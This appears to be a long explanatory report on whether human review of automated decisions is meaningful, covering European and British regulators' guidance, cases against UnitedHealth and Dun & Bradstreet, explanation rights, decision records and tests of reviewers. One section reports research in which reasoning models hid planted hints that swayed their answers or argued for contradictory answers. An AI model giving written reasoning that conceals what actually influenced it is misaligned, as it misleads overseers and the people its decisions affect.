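The AP has also advised organisations on making human intervention meaningful. It consulted on a draft in March 2025 and published the final guidance in July. In its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), it warned that time constraints or an unclear system can affect a reviewer's decision. The guidance gives practical advice on people, technology and design, process, and governance.

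In the consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the AP wrote that human intervention becomes less meaningful as reviewers get less time, but that no single amount of time is right for every decision. It suggested asking how long reviewers usually have, whether that suits the nature of the decision, how many cases they assess each day, and whether they have to meet a minimum. It also warned that daily targets can keep reviewers from taking the time they need.

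This flexibility is reasonable, but it leaves insurers and regulators without a specific number to comply with or enforce. The insurer's own figures may be the best substitute. If its staffing gives handlers far less time per file than its manual assumes, the insurer would struggle to argue that they have enough time without evidence that the files have become simpler.

Several other points in the draft concern obstacles that an organisation might not notice:

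- **Information.** A reviewer should be able to consider facts that the software does not use. If software flags a warehouse worker for starting late, a manager may know that the worker was at the dentist.
- **Authority.** In one example, a manager sees that the software has linked a warning to the wrong employee, but nobody has ever shown the manager how to correct it.
- **Competence.** Reviewers need a general understanding of how the software reaches its results. Otherwise they would have to redo the whole assessment to judge an output.
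- **Screen design.** A risk score in red may suggest that a person has committed fraud before the reviewer has read anything else.
- **Conflicting interests.** An intermediary that assesses insurance claims tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often.

The AP also suggested adding randomly chosen people to those the software selects for investigation, so that reviewers can't assume everyone they review is suspicious. Another suggestion was to have reviewers decide some cases before seeing the software's answer. This would help an organisation measure the software's influence, although the experiments described earlier gave mixed results on whether it improves decisions.

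The AP has since applied its guidance to the Dutch tax authority (Belastingdienst), which uses automated methods to select people for checks. The tax authority's published response lists the AP's concern that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax authority could not yet demonstrate it. An organisation that cannot demonstrate such intervention may have careful reviewers and still be unable to defend its decisions, much like Uber in 2023.

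### Britain's rules and the proposal to change Article 22

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has now replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, so it still matters whether the reviewer was meaningfully involved. The old rule prohibited significant automated decisions unless an exception applied, but the new one generally allows them if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

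A British company therefore has less reason to pretend that its software only advises. It can admit that a decision is automated and provide the safeguards, whereas an EU company might have to stop automating the decision. But the British safeguards depend more on people challenging decisions, and under Australia's Robodebt scheme many people never challenged debts they did not owe.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the ICO expects human involvement to be active, not token. The reviewer needs training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing the software does not count as involvement, because the designers finish their work before the system makes decisions about real people. Review by the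 insurer's handlers could therefore qualify, but the work of the analyst who set the refusal threshold could not.

The draft also excludes systems that only apply rules a person has already set, such as which types of payment card to accept. Organisations that read this exclusion broadly might apply it to systems like Robodebt.

The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the guidance was still a draft in June. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the final version will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

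With the draft, the ICO published a report on recruitment, for which it had spoken to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Many described their tools as "decision support", but the ICO found that in practice the tools often made significant decisions about applicants without meaningful human involvement. Those employers may not have realised that they had to offer applicants a way to contest the result. Because the employers took part voluntarily, the report can't show how common the problem is among all employers.

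Official figures may understate the use of automated decision-making. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO's assessment of the draft guidance's likely effects, cites a 2024 survey in which 1 per cent of businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making, rising to 10 per cent of large ones. The ICO suggests that actual use is low because many systems retain some human involvement. But an employer that wrongly calls its software "decision support" would presumably have answered no. In another survey, 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, but this shows only that they believe somebody checks.

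The EU may also loosen its rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to PPC Land, the new text would turn the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also clarify that an organisation can rely on software alone even if a human could have made the decision. PPC Land still described this as a proposal in August 2026. If it becomes law, European organisations will more often be able to defend a decision openly as automated, and will have less need to prove that a human took part.

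### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, but patients can still challenge an automated decision if the company promised that a human would make it. The case against Cigna depends partly on such a promise, as does a lawsuit that the estate of Gene Lokken and others filed in Minnesota in 2023 against UnitedHealth Group and naviHealth, a company it had acquired.

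The plaintiffs allege that the companies used an AI program called nH Predict to refuse coverage for care that patients needed after leaving hospital. The program predicts how much care a patient is likely to need. The insurance documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

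Judge John Tunheim dismissed several state-law claims because the patients were in private plans under Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, and federal law overrides most state claims about these plans. But he allowed the plaintiffs to argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts and its duty of good faith, because he could assess those claims from the company's documents. He later confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of the terms in those documents.

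UnitedHealth then asked the court to consider first only whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the decisions about the named plaintiffs. If it had not, the case might have ended before anyone examined the company's wider practices. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused. A physician's signature on one file may look normal, but thousands of files could show whether physicians ever departed from the program's predictions.

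On 9 March 2026 Elkins decided which documents and information the company had to provide in *The Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026). The table summarises her order.

| Subject | What UnitedHealth must provide | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The program | How it works, its design goals and expected benefits, whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions, and who developed it | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
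| Money | Savings it expected on care after hospital, and documents on buying naviHealth to handle these claims | General figures on revenue, profit and company value |
| Staff | Performance, pay and disciplinary records for the physicians and coordinators who make recommendations about this care | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | Papers and members of its AI Review Board, and government investigations into its use of AI for these claims | Internal investigations into its other algorithms |
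| Policies | Procedures and training for claims in skilled nursing facilities since January 2017 | Policies for types of facility where it does not use nH Predict |

UnitedHealth must also name the employees who took part in ending coverage for 300 members of the proposed class. It had objected that a complete list would include thousands of people.

Pay and performance records could help show whether a physician felt free to disagree with nH Predict, which the source code could not. If the company rewarded staff for keeping patients' care close to the prediction, a physician could have the formal power to approve more care but a strong reason not to use it. The code could show how nH Predict calculated a prediction, however, and without the code and data the plaintiffs will find it harder to show that the predictions were inaccurate.

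Elkins allowed access to documents from before July 2019, when UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict, so that the plaintiffs can look for changes. She cited a Senate investigation that found the company's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Software replacing physicians' judgement could explain the rise, but so could physicians applying a stricter policy. The training and policy documents may help to distinguish between the two.

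No court has decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promise. The latest schedule, set on 21 May in the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class action. Either side has until 29 July 2027 to ask for a ruling without a trial, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### Which facts help the defence?

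These cases come from different legal systems, and two of the most important disputes are unresolved. Still, the cases suggest what evidence an organisation would need to support a claim that a human made a decision.

| Question | Stronger defence | Weaker defence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the reviewer hear from the person? | She spoke to the person before deciding | Nobody contacted the person |
| What did she see? | The full file, including facts the software did not use | Only the score or a summary |
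| Could she disagree? | She had reversed similar outputs without penalty | Her pay or targets depended on following the software |
| Did she have time? | Logs show enough time for a case of this difficulty | The caseload made reading the file impossible |
| When did she act? | Before the decision took effect | After the person had already lost money or work |
| What can the organisation prove? | Notes from the time explain this decision | It has only a manual describing the usual procedure |
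| What did it promise? | It told people how it uses software | It promised that a professional would decide |

No single fact settles whether a human made the decision. A low override rate doesn't show whether a reviewer was careful, but her notes might, particularly if she cited evidence that was not in the software's recommendation. Identical notes on hundreds of files would suggest that she copied them. A few well-documented reversals would show that she could disagree with the software, but not that she considered doing so in the case before the court.

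Reviewers also can't always give evidence about a decision from memory. A claims handler who approved 120 files in one day is unlikely to remember a particular one when the householder sues a year later. The insurer would have to rely on whatever its systems recorded that day, such as which documents she opened and for how long.

Suppose those records show that the handler read the plumber's report, called the householder and then refused the claim because she still thought the leak was gradual. The insurer would have a good argument that a human made the decision. But the policy covers a burst pipe whoever assesses the claim, so the insurer would still have to pay if the handler was wrong.

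## What explanation can an organisation give after a contested outcome?

Suppose a woman applies for a loan. The lender's software gives her 54 points, below the threshold of 60, and a loan officer approves the refusal. When she asks why, she could mean several things, and so could a court or regulator that takes up her case.

| Explanation | Who mainly needs it | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
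| How the system works in general | People thinking of applying, and regulators | Documentation of the factors, the threshold and the test results |
| What drove this output | The applicant | Her data as the software received them, the version that ran and the points for each factor |
| Who did what and when | A court, an ombudsman or an internal investigator | Times, the documents the officer opened, her notes and her authority to overrule the score |
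| Why the decision was justified under the rules | The applicant and whoever hears her appeal | The lending policy in force that day and the facts of her case |
| What went wrong | Regulators, managers and other applicants with the same problem | A fresh decision on her case and a comparison with similar ones |

A general explanation takes the least work, because a lender can write it once and send it to everybody. Explaining what went wrong usually requires looking at more than one file. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, a single false debt could look like one person's failure to report income, but the fault in the method was much easier to see across many debts.

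### One refusal in detail

The lender's scorecard has three factors.

| Factor | Rule | Her data | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at address | 2 points per year | 2 years | 4 |
| Monthly income | 1 point per €100 | €2,400 | 24 |
| Payment history | Up to 30 points | One late payment | 26 |
| Total | | | 54 |

The loan applicant is six points short. Each year at her address adds two points, so three more years would have been enough. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes how the data would have to change for the result to change. She would also have passed with €600 more a month, or with one more year at her address and €400 more a month. The lender chooses which of these explanations to give her, and she can't do much with advice to wait three years.

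The explanation can still help her. Suppose she has lived in the same building for nine years but moved to a larger flat there two years ago. She now knows that she didn't get the loan because of the two-year figure. Nine years would have earned her 18 points and a total of 68.

However, the applicant can't tell from the explanation whether the officer read her file. The arithmetic would be the same whether the officer had studied her application for twenty minutes or approved forty refusals with one click. She had enclosed a letter from her landlord confirming the nine years, and only a record of what the officer opened could show whether the officer saw it.

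The applicant also cannot tell whether the refusal followed the lender's own rules. Suppose the lending policy treats a move within a building as the same address, but the software restarts the count whenever the flat number changes. The software then calculates the score of 54 correctly from a wrong input, and the refusal breaks the policy. Having found this error, the lender should look for other people who moved within a building, including those who never complained.

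Even a refusal that follows the policy may be unfair. Giving points for time at an address favours people who stay put over tenants, recent immigrants and people who move for work. To defend the rule, the lender would need evidence that isn't in the applicant's file. It would have to show that time at an address helps to predict repayment even after accounting for income and payment history, and check whether the rule puts some groups at an unjustified disadvantage.

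Occasionally a counterfactual exposes an unfair rule. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes a Finnish man whose loan application was automatically rejected. He asked why and learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. A lender that mentions only changes an applicant could make, such as earning more, would not reveal this.

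### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the court papers as CK, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". But the score indicated very good credit standing, which did not fit the refusal.

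In October 2019 an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the decision, or at least adequate reasons for withholding it. The ruling was final, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided the company had done enough, although it had told CK nothing new. She went to court again, and the Vienna judges asked the EU's highest court what such an explanation must contain.

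The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of an individual decision when it is solely automated, a question on which scholars had long disagreed. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form, however complex the system is. A mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because few people could understand either. The court suggested that, in a case like CK's, it might be enough to explain how the result would have changed if the person's data had been different. If the real assessment differed from the score that Dun & Bradstreet gave CK, the company also had to explain the difference.

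An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive much more: the data about her, the formula, the value given to each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, Dun & Bradstreet would also have had to list scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers. Most people could do little with such a list, but a court or regulator could use it to check whether a simple explanation was true. A company therefore has more reason to keep this information than to send it to the person affected.

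Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets allowed it to withhold further explanation. The Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming trade secrets must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule, as Austria's did. The concern is sometimes legitimate, though. Our lender's counterfactual reveals that a year at an address is worth two points, and a competitor could rebuild the scorecard from enough of these explanations.

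On 28 May 2025, an Austrian court applied the ruling and ordered the credit agency to provide a proper explanation within four weeks, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). The order came more than five and a half years after the 2019 decision. In November 2025, PPC Land reports, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it calculated individual scores.

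### The Dutch draft guidance

In April 2026 the Dutch regulator, the AP, published draft guidance on how to give such explanations. It consulted until 26 May and planned to publish the guidance later in the year, according to CPDP's conference notice, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

The Dutch data protection authority (AP) distinguishes two kinds of explanation. Organisations should always offer a general explanation, usually before they decide. A person can then request a specific explanation of their case, and the organisation normally has a month to reply. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) lists what the specific explanation must cover: the personal data that affected the decision, the weight of each factor, intermediate steps such as scores, and how the data led to the outcome. The AP recommends starting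 with a short overview and letting people click through to the details.

The draft also cites an Amsterdam court that found "may", "could" and "possibly" too unclear for an explanation. A lender using such words could list every factor that might have affected a decision without saying which ones did.

Organisations can limit an explanation to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the system, but they need a concrete reason. They must still explain as much as they can, tell the person that the explanation is incomplete and why, and mention the right to complain. The AP knows of no technique that explains automated decisions by the most opaque models well enough. It therefore wants organisations to check, before using a model, whether they can explain its decisions.

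Many people may never ask for a specific explanation. In an AP survey of 1,480 Dutch residents, nearly two in five did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions, according to PPC Land.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* applies to decisions made solely by automated means. If the loan officer actually made the decision, it is disputed whether the GDPR entitles the applicant to an explanation of the score.

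Article 86 of the EU's AI Act could fill this gap. The text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* covers decisions that an organisation makes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems, so it still applies when a human approves the decision. If such a decision significantly affects a person in a way she considers adverse, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right. The Act lists assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but a simple scorecard whose rules people wrote by hand may not count as AI.

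It is less clear whether anyone can use the right yet. A consumer manual from the Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs (2025) gave the right's starting date as 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed many of the Act's rules, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the high-risk dates only for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it falls under the general date and has formally applied since August, according to the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*.

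However, the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed, and they apply to credit scoring only from 2 December 2027. Until then, a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system and so owes no explanation under Article 86. An applicant could reply that the Act already lists credit scoring and that the legislators chose not to postpone the right to an explanation. Both arguments are plausible, so she cannot count on Article 86 before December 2027.

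Neither of these rights covers everything in the first table. An applicant could learn how the software reached 54 and what role it played without learning whether the officer opened the landlord's letter. Public bodies often have a separate duty to justify their decisions. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article written while the AI Act was still a draft, concludes that this duty is a useful starting point when EU bodies rely on AI, but that it leaves several aspects unclear.

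### American notices of refused credit

For about half a century, lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must state the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant she can ask for them. This duty is the same whether a person or a computer made the decision.

The lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score, as in "You scored 54 and needed 60." The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored. According to the official commentary, listing more than four is unlikely to help.

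These notices can still give very little detail. A lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary allows it to write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Our applicant would know which fact to check, but not that three more years would have been enough.

### When explanations of the same score disagree

It can be hard to identify the main reason for a score, even with a scorecard that anyone can add up. The commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one method. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants, and then report the factors on which she fell furthest below that average. Suppose the averages are as follows.

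| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at address | 4 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Monthly income | 24 | 26 | 2 | 34 | 10 |
| Payment history | 26 | 23 | −3 | 22 | −4 |
| Total | 54 | 61 | 7 | 66 | 12 |

Her main problem is her time at the address if the lender compares her with people who just passed, but her income if it compares her with all applicants. The lender could truthfully give either reason, but only the first would prompt her to mention the nine years.

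Explaining more complex models requires attribution methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output. SHAP, a common method, would reproduce the last column of the table (with the signs reversed) if the lender compared her with all applicants. LIME makes many small random changes to a case and fits a simple model to the results, so two runs can give different answers. Different methods can also give different answers because they divide the effect of interacting factors differently.

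In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2024) tested six explanation methods on real datasets and found that they often disagreed. The data scientists they surveyed often settled such disagreements with improvised rules of thumb. According to PPC Land, the AP's draft cites a study that found no available technique complete enough for a person to check a decision.

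A lender should choose its method for explaining decisions before anyone complains and record which one it used. Otherwise it could pick whichever method gives the reason hardest to dispute.

### Running the system again

If the lender has kept the data and the version of its scorecard, it can still recalculate the score of 54 several years later. Reproducing an output is harder with a large language model. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same request 1,000 times and received 80 different answers, even though they had set it to choose the most likely next word each time, which should always produce the same text.

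The differences arose because the server handled varying numbers of requests at once, which changed the order in which it added numbers and therefore how it rounded them. When the researchers rewrote the calculations to prevent this, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

In one test, a model gave differently worded answers to the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman, although all the answers began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Such differences would not necessarily change a loan decision, but they could matter in a borderline case. The supplier may also have changed or withdrawn the model by the time someone complains. A rerun shows how the system behaves now, so the lender has to save the original output to know what the loan officer saw.

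### Can a model explain its own answer?

Under the AP's draft, if a lender asks a language model why it recommended refusal, the model's reply does not count as an explanation. For example, if a model answers "3" when asked for the square root of 9 and adds that 3 times 3 is 9, the second statement supports the answer but does not describe how the model produced it.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks more like a record of the process. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested at Anthropic whether that reasoning is accurate. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per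 cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

A model could similarly be swayed by an applicant's surname but write a convincing explanation about her income. But the models tested date from early 2025, and the researchers had planted the hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for the problem without hints by asking models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Some models tended to answer yes to both and gave plausible arguments each time. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning.

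The low rates are reassuring about this kind of contradiction, but a model can answer consistently and still leave out what influenced it. A lender can test directly for a particular influence, such as the applicant's surname, by changing only that detail, running both versions of the application many times and comparing how often the model recommends refusal. The written reasoning may suggest which influences to test.

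### Reasons written after the complaint

People can also be wrong about their own reasons. *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment in which 120 people chose the more attractive face from pairs of photographs. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs and asked participants why they had chosen the face they had actually rejected. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they often explained the choice without hesitation, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

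Refusing a loan matters much more than choosing a face, and a loan officer has training and a written policy to follow. But she also has to explain her decision months later, after making hundreds of others. When the applicant complains, she opens the file, sees a modest income and writes that she refused the loan because the applicant could not afford it. She may sincerely believe this, but if the log shows that she opened only the page with the score, she did not look at the income documents when she decided.

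The modest income might still be a good reason to refuse. The lender can justify the refusal afterwards if its policy and the facts support it, but it cannot work out what the officer was thinking. American courts make a similar distinction for federal agencies. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), an agency generally has to defend a decision on the grounds it gave at the time.

The lender can avoid the confusion by stating separately what its records show about the original decision and what it thinks of the application now. Managers who weren't there when the decision was made need to be especially careful, because they depend on what colleagues tell them. The chief constable of West Midlands Police, apparently in good faith, gave MPs a false account of where a reference to a non-existent football match had come from.

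### What should a decision record contain?

An adequate decision record preserves what the organisation will no longer be able to find out later.

| Field | In the loan case |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Two years at the address, €2,400 a month and one late payment, with the source and date of each |
| System version and settings | The scorecard version and the threshold of 60; for a language model, also the instructions it received |
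| Output | 54 points, the points for each factor and any explanation on the officer's screen |
| Rules in force | The version of the lending policy that applied that day |
| Reviewer | Who she was and whether she could approve the loan herself |
| What she saw | The pages and documents she opened, and for how long |
| What she did | Approved, changed or escalated the recommendation, and when |
| Her reason | A sentence in her own words, written before the decision took effect, with the evidence she relied on |
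| Contact with the applicant | Any call or request for documents, and the reply |
| Notice | The exact letter that the lender sent |
| Later events | Complaint, appeal, new decision and any correction |

The lender should add later events without changing earlier entries. If the officer could edit her reason after the complaint, nobody would know whether she had written it before or after. A supplier may hold some of the fields, so its contract with the lender needs to give the lender access to them.

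The record also has to cover all decisions, or at least a random sample. If the lender keeps detailed records only for applications it expects to cause trouble, it can't use them to find out how its officers normally work.

### What can the organisation truthfully say?

Suppose the applicant complains six months later. The table shows what the lender could honestly tell her with the full record, with only a log of the approval, and with no record of the decision.

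| Her question | Full record | Only a log of the approval | No record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did I score 54? | "You received only 4 points for your address because our software counted two years." | "We know that an officer approved the refusal, but we can't reconstruct the score." | "We can't reconstruct the score." |
| Did anyone read my landlord's letter? | "No. The officer opened only the page with your score." | "An officer approved the refusal at 14:32 on 3 March. We don't know what she read." | "We don't know whether anyone reviewed your application." |
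| Why did the officer agree? | "She wrote 'below threshold' and gave no other reason." | "We have no record of her reason." | "We have no record of a reason." |
| Was the refusal right? | "No. Our policy counts all nine years, which gives you 68 points." | "We have looked at your documents again and would now approve the loan." | "Please send us your documents, and we will decide again." |
| Has this happened to other people? | "We are checking everyone whose flat number changed." | "We can't tell from the approval log." | "We don't know." |

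An approval log shows only that someone using the officer's account clicked a button, so a lender with no other record should not write that an experienced officer carefully reviewed the application. The lender could add that its policy requires officers to read every document, but it should make clear that this is only the usual procedure. In the Amsterdam drivers' case, Uber relied on a description of its procedure and lost on appeal.

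Full records have limits too. If the officer had kept the landlord's letter open for forty seconds, the lender could say that she opened it, but not that she understood it. A note that mentioned the nine years would be better evidence that she had understood it.

The lender can decide the application again, whatever records it has. The applicant may care more about this than about an explanation of the first decision. But a new decision won't compensate her if she lost a house purchase in the meantime.

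### What recording costs

If the insurer's claims handlers spent two minutes writing a reason for each of their 120 daily decisions, they would use four hours of a seven-and-a-half-hour day and have less than two minutes to read each file. Software can record versions, times and documents automatically, so handlers mainly need to write the reason. The insurer could ask for a full reason for every refusal and for a random sample of payments, whether or not the handler agreed with the software.

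Staff who expect their notes to be used against them may also write for a future investigator. They can paste in a sentence such as "all evidence considered" or list documents they barely read. An AI tool that drafts the reason would make this worse, because the record would contain fluent, specific reasons that no person had thought of. An organisation that uses such a tool should at least save the draft and show what the reviewer changed.

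A lender's lawyers may also prefer thin records because courts can order a company to hand over its records, as the court did in the case against UnitedHealth. A detailed log would help the lender if the officer had read the landlord's letter and hurt it if she had not. The lawyers' advice to keep thin records is understandable, but following it would leave applicants worse off unless courts and regulators hold missing records against the lender.

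Detailed records also threaten privacy. They put a person's income, debts and perhaps health in one place, where a thief or a curious employee could find them. Recording every page that staff open puts their work under close surveillance. The GDPR requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. People can also ask to see much of this data, since the AP's draft treats an algorithm's score as personal data covered by the right of access.

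Organisations can reduce these risks by recording which documents a reviewer opened instead of filming her screen, by restricting who can see the log, and by not using it to rank employees. They also need a date for deleting the log. Regulation B generally requires American lenders to keep records of consumer credit applications for 25 months. A lender elsewhere could keep the file for as long as a refused applicant has to complain or sue, and longer only if she does.

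## Which changes make controls work better?

A good decision record can show that a reviewer missed an error, but it won't make her catch the next one. Regulators and researchers recommend many changes that might help reviewers catch more errors. A change works if people decide more accurately after it, so an organisation can't tell whether a change worked unless it knows how accurately people decided before.

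### Planting known errors

An insurer can measure how often its handlers catch wrong recommendations by planting errors, as researchers do. An experienced reviewer takes closed claims whose correct outcome is known, attaches a wrong recommendation to each and adds them to the ordinary queue at random times. The handlers know that the insurer plants errors, but not in which claims. The software withdraws each planted claim as soon as a handler decides it, so no letter goes out.

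Suppose the insurer plants 60 wrong refusals in a month and the handlers reject 42 of them. Their catch rate is 42 ÷ 60, or 70 per cent. Another 60 files would probably give a slightly different figure, so the insurer also needs a range. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives one:

range = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.7, n = 60 and z = 1.96 (for 95 per cent confidence), the result is (0.732 ± 0.120) ÷ 1.064, or about 57 to 80 per cent. If the insurer then changes its screens and the handlers catch 46 of the next 60 errors, the rise to 77 per cent could easily be chance. With 240 planted errors and the same 70 per cent catch rate, the range would narrow to between 64 and 75 per cent.

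The insurer should also add files with correct recommendations and count how many the handlers reject. Suppose they reject 2 per cent of these, and 5 per cent of the software's real recommendations are wrong. In every 1,000 real recommendations, the handlers then fix 35 errors and create 19 by rejecting correct recommendations. Even at the bottom of the range they would fix 28 or 29, so this review step reduces errors.

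Successful appeals and errors found by redoing old files are good sources of realistic planted errors, because the software actually made those mistakes.

### The airport model

Airports already plant errors on a large scale. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. According to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, such systems usually do this to between 1 and 4 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the software added the item. If it did, she examines the bag again without it. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold.

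Buser and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these images, which 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. They first asked how many images a fair score requires. Reliability, in their sense, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners and not from luck. A score reached a reliability of 0.7, enough for a rough comparison, after about 100 images. Experts recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the person. A formula predicts how reliability r changes when a screener sees k times as many images:

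new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the airport data for the first half-year, 93 images gave a reliability of 0.7, so 159 would give 0.8. If 3 per cent of a claims handler's 120 daily files were planted, she would need 28 working days to see 100 planted files. The airport figures may not apply to insurance, but if they do, an insurer can probably judge its whole team long before it can fairly judge one handler.

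The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. In 1,184 of these covert tests, screeners who scored better on the projected images were more likely to find the real item, which is good evidence that the scores are useful. But screeners found only 79 per cent of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected images. So a screener who detects 90 per cent of projected images will probably miss more than a tenth of real items.

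Some projected images are too easy to spot. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a sample of images and found about a third unrealistic. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, scores rose over the four years until they no longer separated good screeners from very good ones. The screeners may have improved or learned to recognise the images. The system also gave no usable count of false alarms.

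Planted errors may improve detection as well as measure it, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T among Ls when only one screen in ten contained a T. When the researchers added screens with known targets, followed by feedback, the students missed fewer of the other Ts without raising more false alarms. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every added target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os.

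Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested why. The detection rate rose from 68 to 76 per cent, and the students looked sooner at shapes like the ones the researchers had added most often, but they did not inspect more of the screen. An insurer that plants only files about old rust may therefore get handlers who spot rust well but overlook a missing plumber's report. Searching for letters is very different from reading a claim, so the insurer would have to check whether planting files helps at all.

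### Expecting to justify a decision

According to *Check the box!*, an article on hiring software, people may feel less responsible for a task they share with an automated system, much as they do when they share one with a colleague. Telling reviewers they will have to justify their decisions seems a natural remedy.

In an experiment that Skitka describes in *Automation*, students in a flight simulator missed an average of 2.44 of six events when an automated aid failed to announce them, while students who had no aid missed 0.18 of the same six. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students who expected to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than students who did not.

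Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but this is only a correlation, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Making pilots accountable may have had little effect because professionals already feel so accountable at work that an experimenter can't add much.

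A later experiment partly supports this. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were accountable for their performance.

It also matters what people have to account for. A handler may be held accountable for reaching her decision sensibly (process accountability) or for being right (outcome accountability). *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* describes a ten-month forecasting tournament in which researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand people to either kind, both or neither. Accountable forecasters did better than the rest. Outcome accountability improved accuracy more than process accountability did, and the gap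 grew over time, while process accountability led forecasters to share knowledge more effectively. Combining the two gave better accuracy than process accountability alone and better sharing than outcome accountability alone.

Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) found even less benefit from process accountability. In two experiments, people who had to justify how they reached a judgement were less confident but no more accurate. A box marked "reason for decision" may still be useful as a record, but an insurer should not assume it improves handlers' decisions.

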